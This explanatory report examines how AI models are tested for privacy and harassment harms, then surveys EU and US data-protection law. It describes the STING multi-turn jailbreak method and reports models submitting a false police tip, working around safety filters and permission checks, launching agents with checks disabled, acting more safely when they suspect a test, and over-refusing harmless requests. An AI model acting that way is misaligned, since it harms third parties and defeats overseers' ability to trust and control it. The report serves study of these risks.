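When a model refuses a request, the user can try again with a more convincing story. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests this with STING, a system that plays a persistent user. One model invents a harmless persona and divides a harmful goal into steps. A second model talks to the agent being tested and changes its approach when the agent refuses. Two judges check for refusals and completed steps. STING can try ten plans of up to ten turns each.

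Talokar and colleagues used 176 prompts from AgentHarm, covering harassment along with other harms, and scored the agents in the same way.

| Model | Score after one direct request | Best score from up to ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0% | 32.3% |

Part of the increase may come from having more attempts. The second column of scores takes the best result for each prompt, whereas the direct request got only one try. In AgentHarm, taking the best of five attempts with the same jailbreak raised GPT-4o's score from 70.7% to 83.7%. A fairer comparison would repeat the direct request as many times as STING tries a new plan. But a determined harasser would also keep trying, so the higher scores are closer to how a model would respond to such a person.

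Talokar and colleagues also measure how quickly a model gives in. Let Dis(s) be the share of tasks on which at least one of the first s plans has succeeded. Adding up these shares over a budget of S plans gives a score they call restricted mean jailbreak discovery:

RMJD(S) = Dis(1) + Dis(2) + … + Dis(S)

Suppose two models each fail on 60% of tasks within three plans. The first model's failures all come on the first plan, so it scores 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8. The second has failed on 20% of tasks after one plan, 40% after two and 60% after three, so it scores 1.2. Their ordinary success rates would be the same, but the second model would be more likely to stop a person who gives up after one refusal.

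Splitting a goal into steps also weakens filters that examine one message at a time. One such filter reduced Qwen3-Next's harmful score in English by 3.8%. A general safety instruction reduced that score by 38.9%, but also lowered the model's score on harmless tasks by 5.7%.

### A test matrix

A model could do well on all these tests and still help someone target a person in a situation none of them covers. A sound set of tests would vary at least five conditions.

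| Condition | Settings | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Private individual or public figure | Whether the model gives people like Ines more protection than officials |
| Purpose | Stated or hidden | Whether refusals depend on the user's honesty |
| Search | On or off | What retrieval adds, and whether having tools makes the model more willing |
| Length | One turn or many | Whether the model notices harmless questions that add up |
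| Initiative | Requested or unasked | Whether the model targets people whom nobody has told it to target |

If someone makes a request, the other four conditions can combine in 16 ways. If no one does, there is no purpose to state or hide, so the remaining three conditions add eight combinations, for a total of 24. Testers should keep the person, the posts and the wording the same except where a condition requires a change. Otherwise, models might refuse more requests about private individuals only because those requests sounded nastier.

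Each harmful case also needs a similar but harmless one. A request to unmask Ines, for example, might be paired with a reporter's question about who runs an account that praises the housing developer. Without the harmless cases, a model that refused every question about a named person would get a perfect score.

The man with the grudge wants to find a private individual, hides his purpose, uses search and spreads his questions over many turns. AgentHarm states the purpose in a single prompt. STING hides it but still uses imitation tools, and the harassment benchmark has no search. Wen and Li's indirect method, applied to Anthropic's interviews, comes closest to his case, but it ends once somebody has been found and doesn't include a request for a message.

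Testing whether an agent targets people without being asked requires a different kind of test, because there is no harmful request to refuse. Testers could give the agent an ordinary job, such as gathering support for a campaign against a housing scheme, on a sealed copy of a town forum where an invented resident has argued well for the scheme. They would then see whether the agent starts looking into her past. Running the same job without her comment would show whether the comment caused the search. The replays of the AI Security Institute incident worked similarly, with a simulator in place of the maintainer.

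### How to score the results

AgentHarm scores agents mostly with ordinary code, which checks whether an agent used the right tools in the right order or wrote to the right address. A judge model answers only narrow questions, such as whether a phishing email is plausible and personalized. This limits errors from the judge model, but the code can wrongly mark down an agent that completes the task in an unexpected way.

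Counting refusals takes care. Andriushchenko and colleagues had their judge read everything an agent wrote, because some agents refused only after using several tools. By then, a real agent might have searched for the victim or sent the first message. Sometimes GPT-4o didn't openly refuse but wrote a respectful message instead of the insulting one it was supposed to send.

People need to check the judges as well. In STING, human reviewers checked 570 samples and found that the refusal judge had 98% precision and 93% recall. Its mistakes matter more than in an ordinary test, because its verdicts also determine when the attacking model changes its approach. Padhi and colleagues found that a judge model generally rated the harassment in their generated conversations as less severe than three human annotators did.

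AgentDoxx checks names with software instead of a judge model. The software compares each answer with accepted versions of the true name and requires a similarity of at least 0.80 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. This threshold is low enough that a few wrong answers may have counted as right. For example, "Anna Miller" and "Anna Mitchell" score about 0.92.

Even an accurate score for a model's final answers can miss much of the exposure. Wen and Li told models not to identify anyone in 143 interviews whose interviewees had previously been identified by at least one of 12 set-ups. Average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, it had already found the right one in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave no correct names but retrieved them for 62% of the interviews. Many answers left out the name but described the person's job, employer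 and research closely enough to help someone else find it.

Testers need to examine the model's searches as well as its answer. If the subject is a real person, reviewers have to read private material about them to judge whether the model protected that person's privacy. Using invented subjects avoids this problem, and code that checks the search results for a known name can reduce how much anyone has to read.

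### The risks of a live web test

Even a test with no human target can affect people if the model can act on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real site, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some cases involved US government sites. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

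According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing and included a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, but the page didn't describe a suspect.

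The instructions had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't mentioned forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion towards someone who lived nearby.

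Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system Anthropic had already built, which blocks a model's action and alerts a human if the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets online. This system would probably not be enough for a test like the one in Philadelphia, where the model was supposed to use real websites.

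Testers can limit a model's live access to searching. The agents in AgentDoxx could search the web but had no tool for submitting a form or sending a message. This prevents accidents like the false tip, though the queries still send real names to the search company. Using a saved copy of the web also keeps the names from leaving the test, and lets testers repeat a search under identical conditions. But a saved copy can't show whether a model would find the comment Ines posted this morning.

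## What tests can show before release

Before releasing a model, a developer would like to know how many people like Ines it will harm. That depends on whether the model can target someone, whether it will do so when a user asks, whether it ever does so unasked, and how much harm follows once people are using it. The developer can measure the first three, at least roughly, but can only estimate the harm.

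### Four separate quantities

Capability is the easiest thing to measure before release. Testers give the model a task with a known answer, such as finding the owner of a pseudonymous account, and count its successes. They often use a copy that doesn't refuse, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. The result is a minimum, since better software may later get more out of the same model. Argus, for example, exposed more about its synthetic users than a single agent with the same tools did.

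Compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. Testers can measure it for any set of requests they write, and most published figures on privacy and harassment are compliance rates. But a model that refuses every explicit request to identify an anonymous poster may still answer three innocent-looking questions that together reveal who she is. A model that never refuses but is too weak to identify her could still do damage by naming her colleague instead.

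Testers have to give a model ordinary work and watch it to measure what it does unasked. Anthropic counted unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in nine of 43 runs, which by a standard calculation is consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 35%. The rate for another job, such as campaigning against a housing scheme, could be far outside that range.

How much harm a model does after release depends on how many users want to hurt someone, what they would have done without the model, and what happens to their victims. Simulations are a weak substitute for evidence from real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test of simulated influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called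 the result inconclusive, partly because the model's targets were also simulated.

### Scores for personal data and harassment

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. OpenAI's cards include pass rates, meaning the share of answers that don't break its content rules. In 2025, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and act on websites. The company reported pass rates of 99.6% and 98.8% on the standard test for two categories of personal data. On a harder set of prompts, the reported rates were 93.2% for personal data and 80.3% for threatening harassment, so about one in five answers to the harassment prompts broke the rules.

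OpenAI used similarly hard prompts for later models.

| Model | Personal data, harder test | Harassment, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.5% | 67.2% |
| ChatGPT agent | 93.2% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 100% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.6% | 85.9% |

The o3 and ChatGPT agent scores come from an earlier test, so they can be compared only with each other. Among the later models, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, improved on its predecessor in both columns, while GPT-5.2 Instant got worse on harassment. OpenAI built the later test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

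A pass means only that the output didn't break OpenAI's policy. A browsing agent could still pass if it read everything a stranger had ever posted but declined to summarise it.

Anthropic tests its models with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, and to 99.53% on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions. It refused no harmless test requests through the API and 0.34% of them on the website. Fable 5.1 scored lower than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs, so the overall score is a poor guide to how it handles requests related to stalking.

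A longer test of tracking and surveillance is more relevant. A second model plays a user with a persona and tactics, and Anthropic counts the conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Without the safety instructions, the new model did worse on this test than Mythos 5. Anthropic shows the scores only in a chart and doesn't say how many scenarios the test contains.

A new test of influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and covers the profiling of dissidents and activists. The model fails if it gives even partial help. Anthropic's reviewers also noticed two behaviors that would help a user with a grudge. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

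A case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 shows how hard it is to decide where a model should stop helping. The model built categories for profiling people but declined to sort social media posts into them. That refusal would hinder someone with 50,000 posts to sort, but the man could sort Ines's five posts himself. Anthropic substantially rewrote its surveillance test for this release, so the new scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards.

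Neither company's scores separate private individuals from public figures, show how often a model accuses the wrong person, or compare the model with a search engine. Outsiders also have few ways to check the scores. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it assessed the quality of the reporting, not the models.

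Developers give more attention to dangers that could kill or disrupt on a large scale than to the targeting of individuals. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The strong safeguards described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) concern cybersecurity and biology. These are reasonable priorities, but a threat to one pharmacy worker will never come near that scale.

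### The Apertus test for defamation

Apertus 1.5 is a pair of open-weight models from two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test specifically about private people. It covers the case where an innocent user looks somebody up and gets an answer that is partly false and damaging.

The testers tried to make the models accept that an invented lawsuit was real. They also tried to make the models write biographies accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian.

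The models refused to write most of the biographies. When they wrote one, they added a disclaimer or described no recognisable person. They almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, which the team had chosen because it has relatively little training text. Results varied widely across languages and names. The team judged the models better than other commonly used open-weight models and decided not to block the release.

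Xu and colleagues give no failure rates for this test, so "the vast majority" of refusals could mean 80% or 99%. Some of the refusals may also reflect a general reluctance to answer. In a test for needless refusals, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5% over the last stages of training, though some of the prompts did deserve a refusal. If general caution explains the good result on defamation, retraining the model to stop refusing will remove much of the protection. The team did test copies with their refusals removed, but only for weapons, disinformation and some other malicious uses, not defamation.

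To protect privacy in general, the team removed personal data from the training text and used a training method that discourages memorization. Neither measure protects Ines if someone connects the model to a search engine.

Comparing a model with its rivals makes some sense when people can already download a more harmful one. But if every developer relies only on that comparison, nobody has to decide whether the common standard is good enough. Releasing a model for download is also hard to reverse, because the developer can't recall the copies.

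### A fair comparison with ordinary search

The Apertus team used other models as its baseline. An estimate of the marginal risk to Ines should compare what the man could do with a model to what he could do without one, including with a people-search site. Xu and colleagues compared their models with a quick web search, but only for weapons.

A fair experiment would recruit volunteers with no public role who agree to let strangers look for them. Researchers would randomly assign other participants to search with a search engine alone, a search engine and a people-search site, or both of these plus an AI model. All searchers would start with the same facts and time limit. The AI group has to keep the older tools because a real attacker would also use them. The search engine's own AI-written answers have to be turned off, or the baseline will already include a model.

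The researchers would count correct names, wrong names and minutes spent. If the three groups identified 40%, 55% and 60% of the volunteers, the model would have added only five percentage points, even though a journalist could truthfully report that people with AI found 60% of their targets. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 1,500 searches per group.

Speed might matter more. If a search takes 3 minutes with the model and 25 minutes with the other tools, a user identifies about 12 people an hour with the model and 1.3 without it. As in phishing, the time saved would matter most to someone with many targets.

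Paid participants will also keep searching when an angry neighbour might have given up. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

extra people found = *N* × *m* × *c* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

Here *N* is the number of requests to find somebody, *m* the share that are malicious, and *c* the share of malicious requests the model helps with. The chance of success is *s*₁ with the model and *s*₀ without it. Suppose there are a million requests, one in 1,000 is malicious, and the model helps with 5% of those, or 50 requests. If the chances of success are 60% with the model and 55% without it, the users find 2.5 more people than they would have otherwise. If none of the 50 users would have tried without the model, *s*₀ is zero and they find 30 more.

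Tests before release can estimate *c* and *s*₁. An experiment like this one can estimate *s*₀ for people who make the effort, but not how many real users would make it. The developer can learn *N* and *m* only from real use.

### What 1,000 clean tests rule out

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

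(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

If a model has no failures in 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%, which would mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of tests. To rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million tests with no failures.

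The calculation also assumes that one test's outcome doesn't predict another's. Anthropic's test of influence operations has 160 conversations, ten for each of 16 scenarios. If their outcomes were independent, a perfect score would allow a failure rate of up to 1.9%. If all ten conversations in a scenario always ended the same way, the developer would have only 16 independent tests, and the limit would be about 17%. The actual limit is probably between the two.

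A user can also try again. At a failure rate of 0.3% per attempt, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 5.8% chance of getting help at least once.

The hardest condition to meet is that real requests are similar to the tests. Developers write test prompts to fit a policy or choose ones that earlier models got wrong, so the prompts aren't a random sample of what users will ask. Someone looking for Ines might upload a screenshot and ask about a local nickname that no tester has heard of.

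If one user finds a wording that gets a model to comply and posts it on a forum, thousands may copy it, and a weakness that affected one test prompt in 1,000 could become common. Tests can also overstate the failure rate. Most people never ask a model to threaten anyone, so it may fail far less often across all use than on a hard harassment test, even if determined harassers succeed more often than the test suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

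### Changes that make a test out of date

A company can test a model without a tool such as web search, then add the tool later. Kim and colleagues' phishing experiments showed that adding a tool can make a model more likely to help, as well as give it more information.

Test conversations usually start with no memory of earlier ones, but a model that has memory could connect last month's question about pharmacy shifts with today's question about a staff photograph. That might help the model notice what the user is doing, or it might just save the user some work.

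How often a model fails also depends on the instructions it gets from the company that builds a product on it. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests without instructions and on 0.47% with the instructions used on claude.ai. Other companies write their own instructions, which may be less careful. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote some that encouraged a fight.

The web also changes after a test. If the hospital publishes its photograph of the night team a week later, a model that couldn't identify Ines during the test may now be able to, even though the model and the request are the same.

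### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves otherwise.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for internal signs linking awareness of a test to an actual choice, and found them in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises that result because Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

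It is hard to know how far to discount a good score without knowing how often the model suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 900 of them. In the worst case, only the other 100 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and its failure rate in that situation could be as high as about 3%, compared with about 0.3% if all 1,000 tests counted.

Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss than good behaviour, because a model that thinks it is being watched has a reason to behave well. But a model may excuse an attack by deciding that its victim is simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

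Testers can measure how signs of a test affect an agent's behaviour by running the same scenario with more and less obvious signs. For instance, an agent on a copy of a town forum might leave Ines alone because it has noticed that every account dates from the same week. If it investigates her once the dates look natural, its earlier good behaviour was misleading.

### What developers learn after release

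Monitoring can catch behaviour too rare for tests to find reliably. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very occasionally launching other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. A set of 1,000 independent tests would miss a one-in-10,000 behaviour about 90% of the time. Monitoring may become less dependable, though. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-deployment tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor.

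OpenAI tries to forecast some of this before release by simulating how people will use a model. It has used the method to forecast changes in how often GPT-5.6 produces disallowed content. For GPT-6 Astra, it also forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Programmers' requests can show how a model handles a difficult coding task, but they are a poor guide to how people would use a model to look for strangers.

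In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and watches what happens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one version for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers, and another for everyone. The version for everyone had extra safeguards, which triggered in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Vetted security teams are unlikely to use the model to stalk anyone, so a release limited to them reveals little about harassment.

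A developer would learn more by giving a new search tool to a random 1% of ordinary users. But if those users made 10,000 requests to find people and one in 1,000 was malicious, there would be only about ten malicious requests, and the developer might not recognise them.

Reports from victims can show what no test measures, such as whether a message frightened someone into leaving a campaign. But Ines isn't a customer of the company whose model the man used, and she may not know which model wrote the message, or whether any did. The victim of a convincing scam may never learn that someone profiled her. The number of reports is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims.

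A company can trace a reported message only if it has kept the conversation that produced it. According to Mowshowitz's review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable 5. If Ines reported a threat after six weeks, a record kept for only 30 days would be gone. Keeping every conversation for a year would help her but would further reduce other customers' privacy.

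The stored conversation would also contain Ines's personal details, possibly the whole profile the man compiled. An employee or a hacker could read it on the servers of a company she has never dealt with. The company could reduce this risk by keeping only the conversations its software flags and quickly deleting the rest, but then it would lose the ones that look harmless, and the man would have made his look harmless.

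## Data protection law and public posts

If Ines lives in the European Union, she has rights over the stored conversation about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, protects the people described in data, whether or not they are customers. The UK kept its own version after Brexit. In most of the United States, her rights would be much weaker because she wrote the posts in public.

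### Why a public post is still personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and it has no general exception for information that the person has published. A pseudonymous post is personal data if someone could identify its author by means they are reasonably likely to use, considering the cost, time and available technology. A post that was once too expensive to trace can therefore become personal data when tracing becomes cheap. Lermen and colleagues were able to run their searches cheaply, which suggests that this has happened to many pseudonymous posts.

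The platform, the AI company and the man all handle Ines's posts, but their duties differ.

| Rule | Platform | AI company | The man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household exemption | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | May apply until he publishes |
| Legal basis | Ines asked it to display her posts | Usually legitimate interests | Hard to find one for intimidation |
| Notice | When she signs up | Within a month, with exceptions | The same, if he isn't exempt |
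| Objection and erasure | Must delete her post on request, with exceptions | Must stop if she objects, unless it has overriding grounds | The same, if he isn't exempt |

A platform also has to design its service with privacy in mind. In 2022, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €265 million because Facebook's contact-finding tools had let outsiders collect users' details in bulk. A platform that lets software copy a whole town's posts could face a similar complaint.

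### When a private person has to comply

The GDPR exempts a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law with the same exemption, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing information to an unlimited number of people isn't a private activity. A church volunteer in Sweden had put up web pages about her colleagues, with some phone numbers and a mention of one person's medical leave. The exemption didn't cover the pages, even though they were good-humoured and she took them down when colleagues objected.

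If the man posts his profile of Ines on a public page, he therefore has to follow the GDPR. It is less clear whether he has to if he shares it in a group chat of forty people. If he keeps the profile on his laptop, he is probably exempt, though a later case, *Ryneš* (2014), leaves room for argument. The Court refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath, because it recorded people outside his private sphere. Someone who studies a stranger is arguably also looking outside his private sphere.

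The exemption covers only the man. A company that supplies the tools for a personal activity still has to comply with data protection law, so an AI company can't use its customer's exemption as a defense.

### Legitimate interests and notice

AI companies rarely ask people like Ines for consent. They usually rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis with three conditions. The company must have a lawful interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people the data describes must not override that interest.

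The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied these conditions to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that a company can meet them when developing or running a model. But a post being public is only one consideration, along with the author's privacy settings, the context in which they wrote it, and whether they know it is online. Safeguards such as honouring websites' requests not to collect their pages can decide the matter in a company's favour.

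The Opinion says little about live search, but the same conditions apply. Ines would expect neighbours to read her comment on the housing scheme, and a model that summarises the local debate uses it much as she intended. She would hardly expect a model to combine it with her other posts to work out when she is away. The company could therefore have a legitimate interest in producing the summary but not the timetable of her absences.

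A company that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. That exception is plausible for a company collecting billions of pages, but less so when its model has just compiled a profile of one named woman for a man targeting her. Telling her would protect her from him, but the same rule could alert a corrupt official that a reporter is asking about them. EU countries can make exceptions for journalism, though an AI company may not know which of its users are journalists.

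Ines can also object for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. A threat that quotes her posts would be a strong reason, but the harm would already have begun by the time she received the threat.

### What one public statement permits

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. Two of Ines's posts may qualify, since her joke about sleep touches on her health and her defence of the housing scheme may reveal her politics. Companies can't process such data unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public".

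The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems tested the limits of that exception in a case against Meta. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, and Meta also held data about his visits to other companies' websites and apps. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)*, decided in October 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether his statement allowed Meta to use such data for advertising.

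SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* explains that the Court thought Schrems might have manifestly made his sexual orientation public, and left the Austrian court to decide. The Court held that even if he had, Meta could not use that as permission to process other data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere. It also held that a platform can't combine all the personal data it has obtained and use it for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

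The case concerned advertising, so its effect on AI search is uncertain. By the same reasoning, though, a company could not treat one mention of an illness by Ines as permission to search everything else about her for symptoms. The exception also covers only what people publish about themselves. Ines posted her son's birthday, and the hospital may have posted the photograph of her colleagues, so neither the boy nor the colleagues made those facts public.

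### Whether the law covers inferred facts

A profile that describes Ines's routine is about her, even though she never published that routine. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because the definition includes opinions and assessments. A false inference about Ines is also personal data, and she could ask the company to correct it.

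The Court went further in 2022, in a case about a Lithuanian law that required some officials to declare their interests online. It held that publishing a partner's name could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, which brought the name under Article 9. If that ruling is read broadly, much ordinary text would count as sensitive, because a model can infer a person's health or politics from posts that mention neither. A company then couldn't comply just by filtering out posts that mention illnesses or political parties.

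The right to correct an inference is limited. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that EU law gives people little control over how companies evaluate them. For example, Ines might be able to correct the claim that she leaves her son alone, but she would find it harder to challenge a vague judgement that she seems "unreliable", because there is no obvious right answer. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance.

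### Erasure when a model searches live

Information about Ines could be in four places: the original page, a search company's index, a model's weights and the man's stored conversation.

A model's weights are the hardest to change. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model doesn't store personal data, which would leave nothing to erase. The EDPB disagreed in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data used to train it, either deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A developer would have to show this for the whole model, not just for someone as obscure as Ines.

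Deleting a page hides it from live searches, but many pages will stay up, some of them lawfully. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove a page from the results for someone's name even if the publisher can keep the page online. The judges noted that searching for a name can produce a detailed profile from facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. This is at least as true of asking an AI model about a person.

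The remedy works less well for a chatbot. Google can remove a link from the results for Ines's name, but the man starts with her pseudonym or a description of her. The model then works out her routine from scratch, so there may be no stored profile to delete beforehand. To block such answers, the chatbot's developer would have to keep Ines's details permanently on a list of people it must not profile. For the block to cover her posts, she would also have to tell the developer which pseudonym is hers, and that is the connection she wants to hide.

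The man's stored conversation is a more conventional record, and Ines could ask for a copy or ask to have it erased. But if it mentions only her pseudonym, a search for her name won't find it.

### Clearview AI in Europe and the UK

The Clearview AI cases show how regulators apply these rules to public material, and how hard it can be to enforce them against a foreign company. Clearview's facial recognition tool, which it sells mainly to police, turns each face in its collection of web photographs into a numerical code. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) puts the collection at more than 60 billion images. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that Clearview had broken the GDPR and fined it a total of nearly €100 million.

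EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the rules at issue in the Dutch case, including those on legal basis, sensitive data, notice and people's access to their own data. Clearview didn't contest the €30.5 million fine in time, so it lost the right to appeal. But DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the regulator didn't expect the company to pay, and that Clearview hadn't paid an earlier French fine of €20 million. In October 2025 noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where its executives could in principle go to prison.

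The British case against Clearview AI is still undecided. The UK regulator, the ICO, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022, according to its *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026, and no judgment had appeared by early December.

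Much of Clearview AI's appeal depends on the word "monitoring". UK data protection law reaches a company with no UK base if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. Clearview denies that its technology does this. It also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026). The court must also decide whether Clearview falls outside the law's scope because it works for foreign police and security agencies (Rijo, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, 2026). Even if Clearview loses, it may not have to pay, because the Upper Tribunal sent the question of the fine back to the lower tribunal (RPC, *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection*, 2026).

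A foreign company that profiled people from their posts could also argue that it wasn't monitoring them, though recording someone's habits seems more like monitoring than matching two photographs does. EU data protection law is easier to apply to large AI companies because most of the American and Chinese ones have their EU headquarters in Ireland, according to noyb's *AI* (2026).

### What may change in the GDPR

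In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of its GDPR changes is in force. The member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but final talks can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own, as White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

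One proposal would have made the definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. A company that couldn't reasonably identify Ines from her pseudonymous posts could then have treated them as non-personal, even if another company could identify her. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection authorities objected that the change went further than the courts had and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. The governments rejected it. The change might not have helped a company whose own model could work out who Ines is.

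The governments accepted a new article on legitimate interests in AI, although a draft in May had dropped it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The campaign group noyb calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data lawful if the use involved AI. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note on the Commission's original version, predicted little practical change, because companies can already claim a legitimate interest in AI if they justify it case by case.

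For Ines, the right to object may matter more. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to this use of personal data. According to noyb, the governments' text refers only to the existing right, which a company can override.

### Public information in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and the states that have passed their own usually exclude "publicly available" information. California's exclusion covers government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. All five of Ines's posts would probably fall under it.

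A profile based on public posts might still count as personal information under California law. The state's definition includes inferences that a business uses to profile someone, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that this applies even when the underlying facts come from public sources. Ines could therefore have a right to see the conclusion that she is away at night, though not the joke it came from. But the law covers only businesses that are above a certain size or deal heavily in personal data, so it wouldn't apply to the man.

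Biometric law is stricter in Illinois, where people sued Clearview for using their public photographs. A proposed settlement would have given them a stake in the company instead of cash. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court rejected the deal, partly because no representative of the nationwide group had agreed to such "meager" benefits.

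Most American lawsuits about scraping, the automated copying of web pages, are between platforms and the companies that copy from them. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court held that copying public profiles probably didn't break the federal law against computer hacking. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had broken its terms of use. In 2024, another court ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit a company from scraping public pages while logged out. None of these decisions gave the people whose data was scraped a right to object.

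### California's deletion platform

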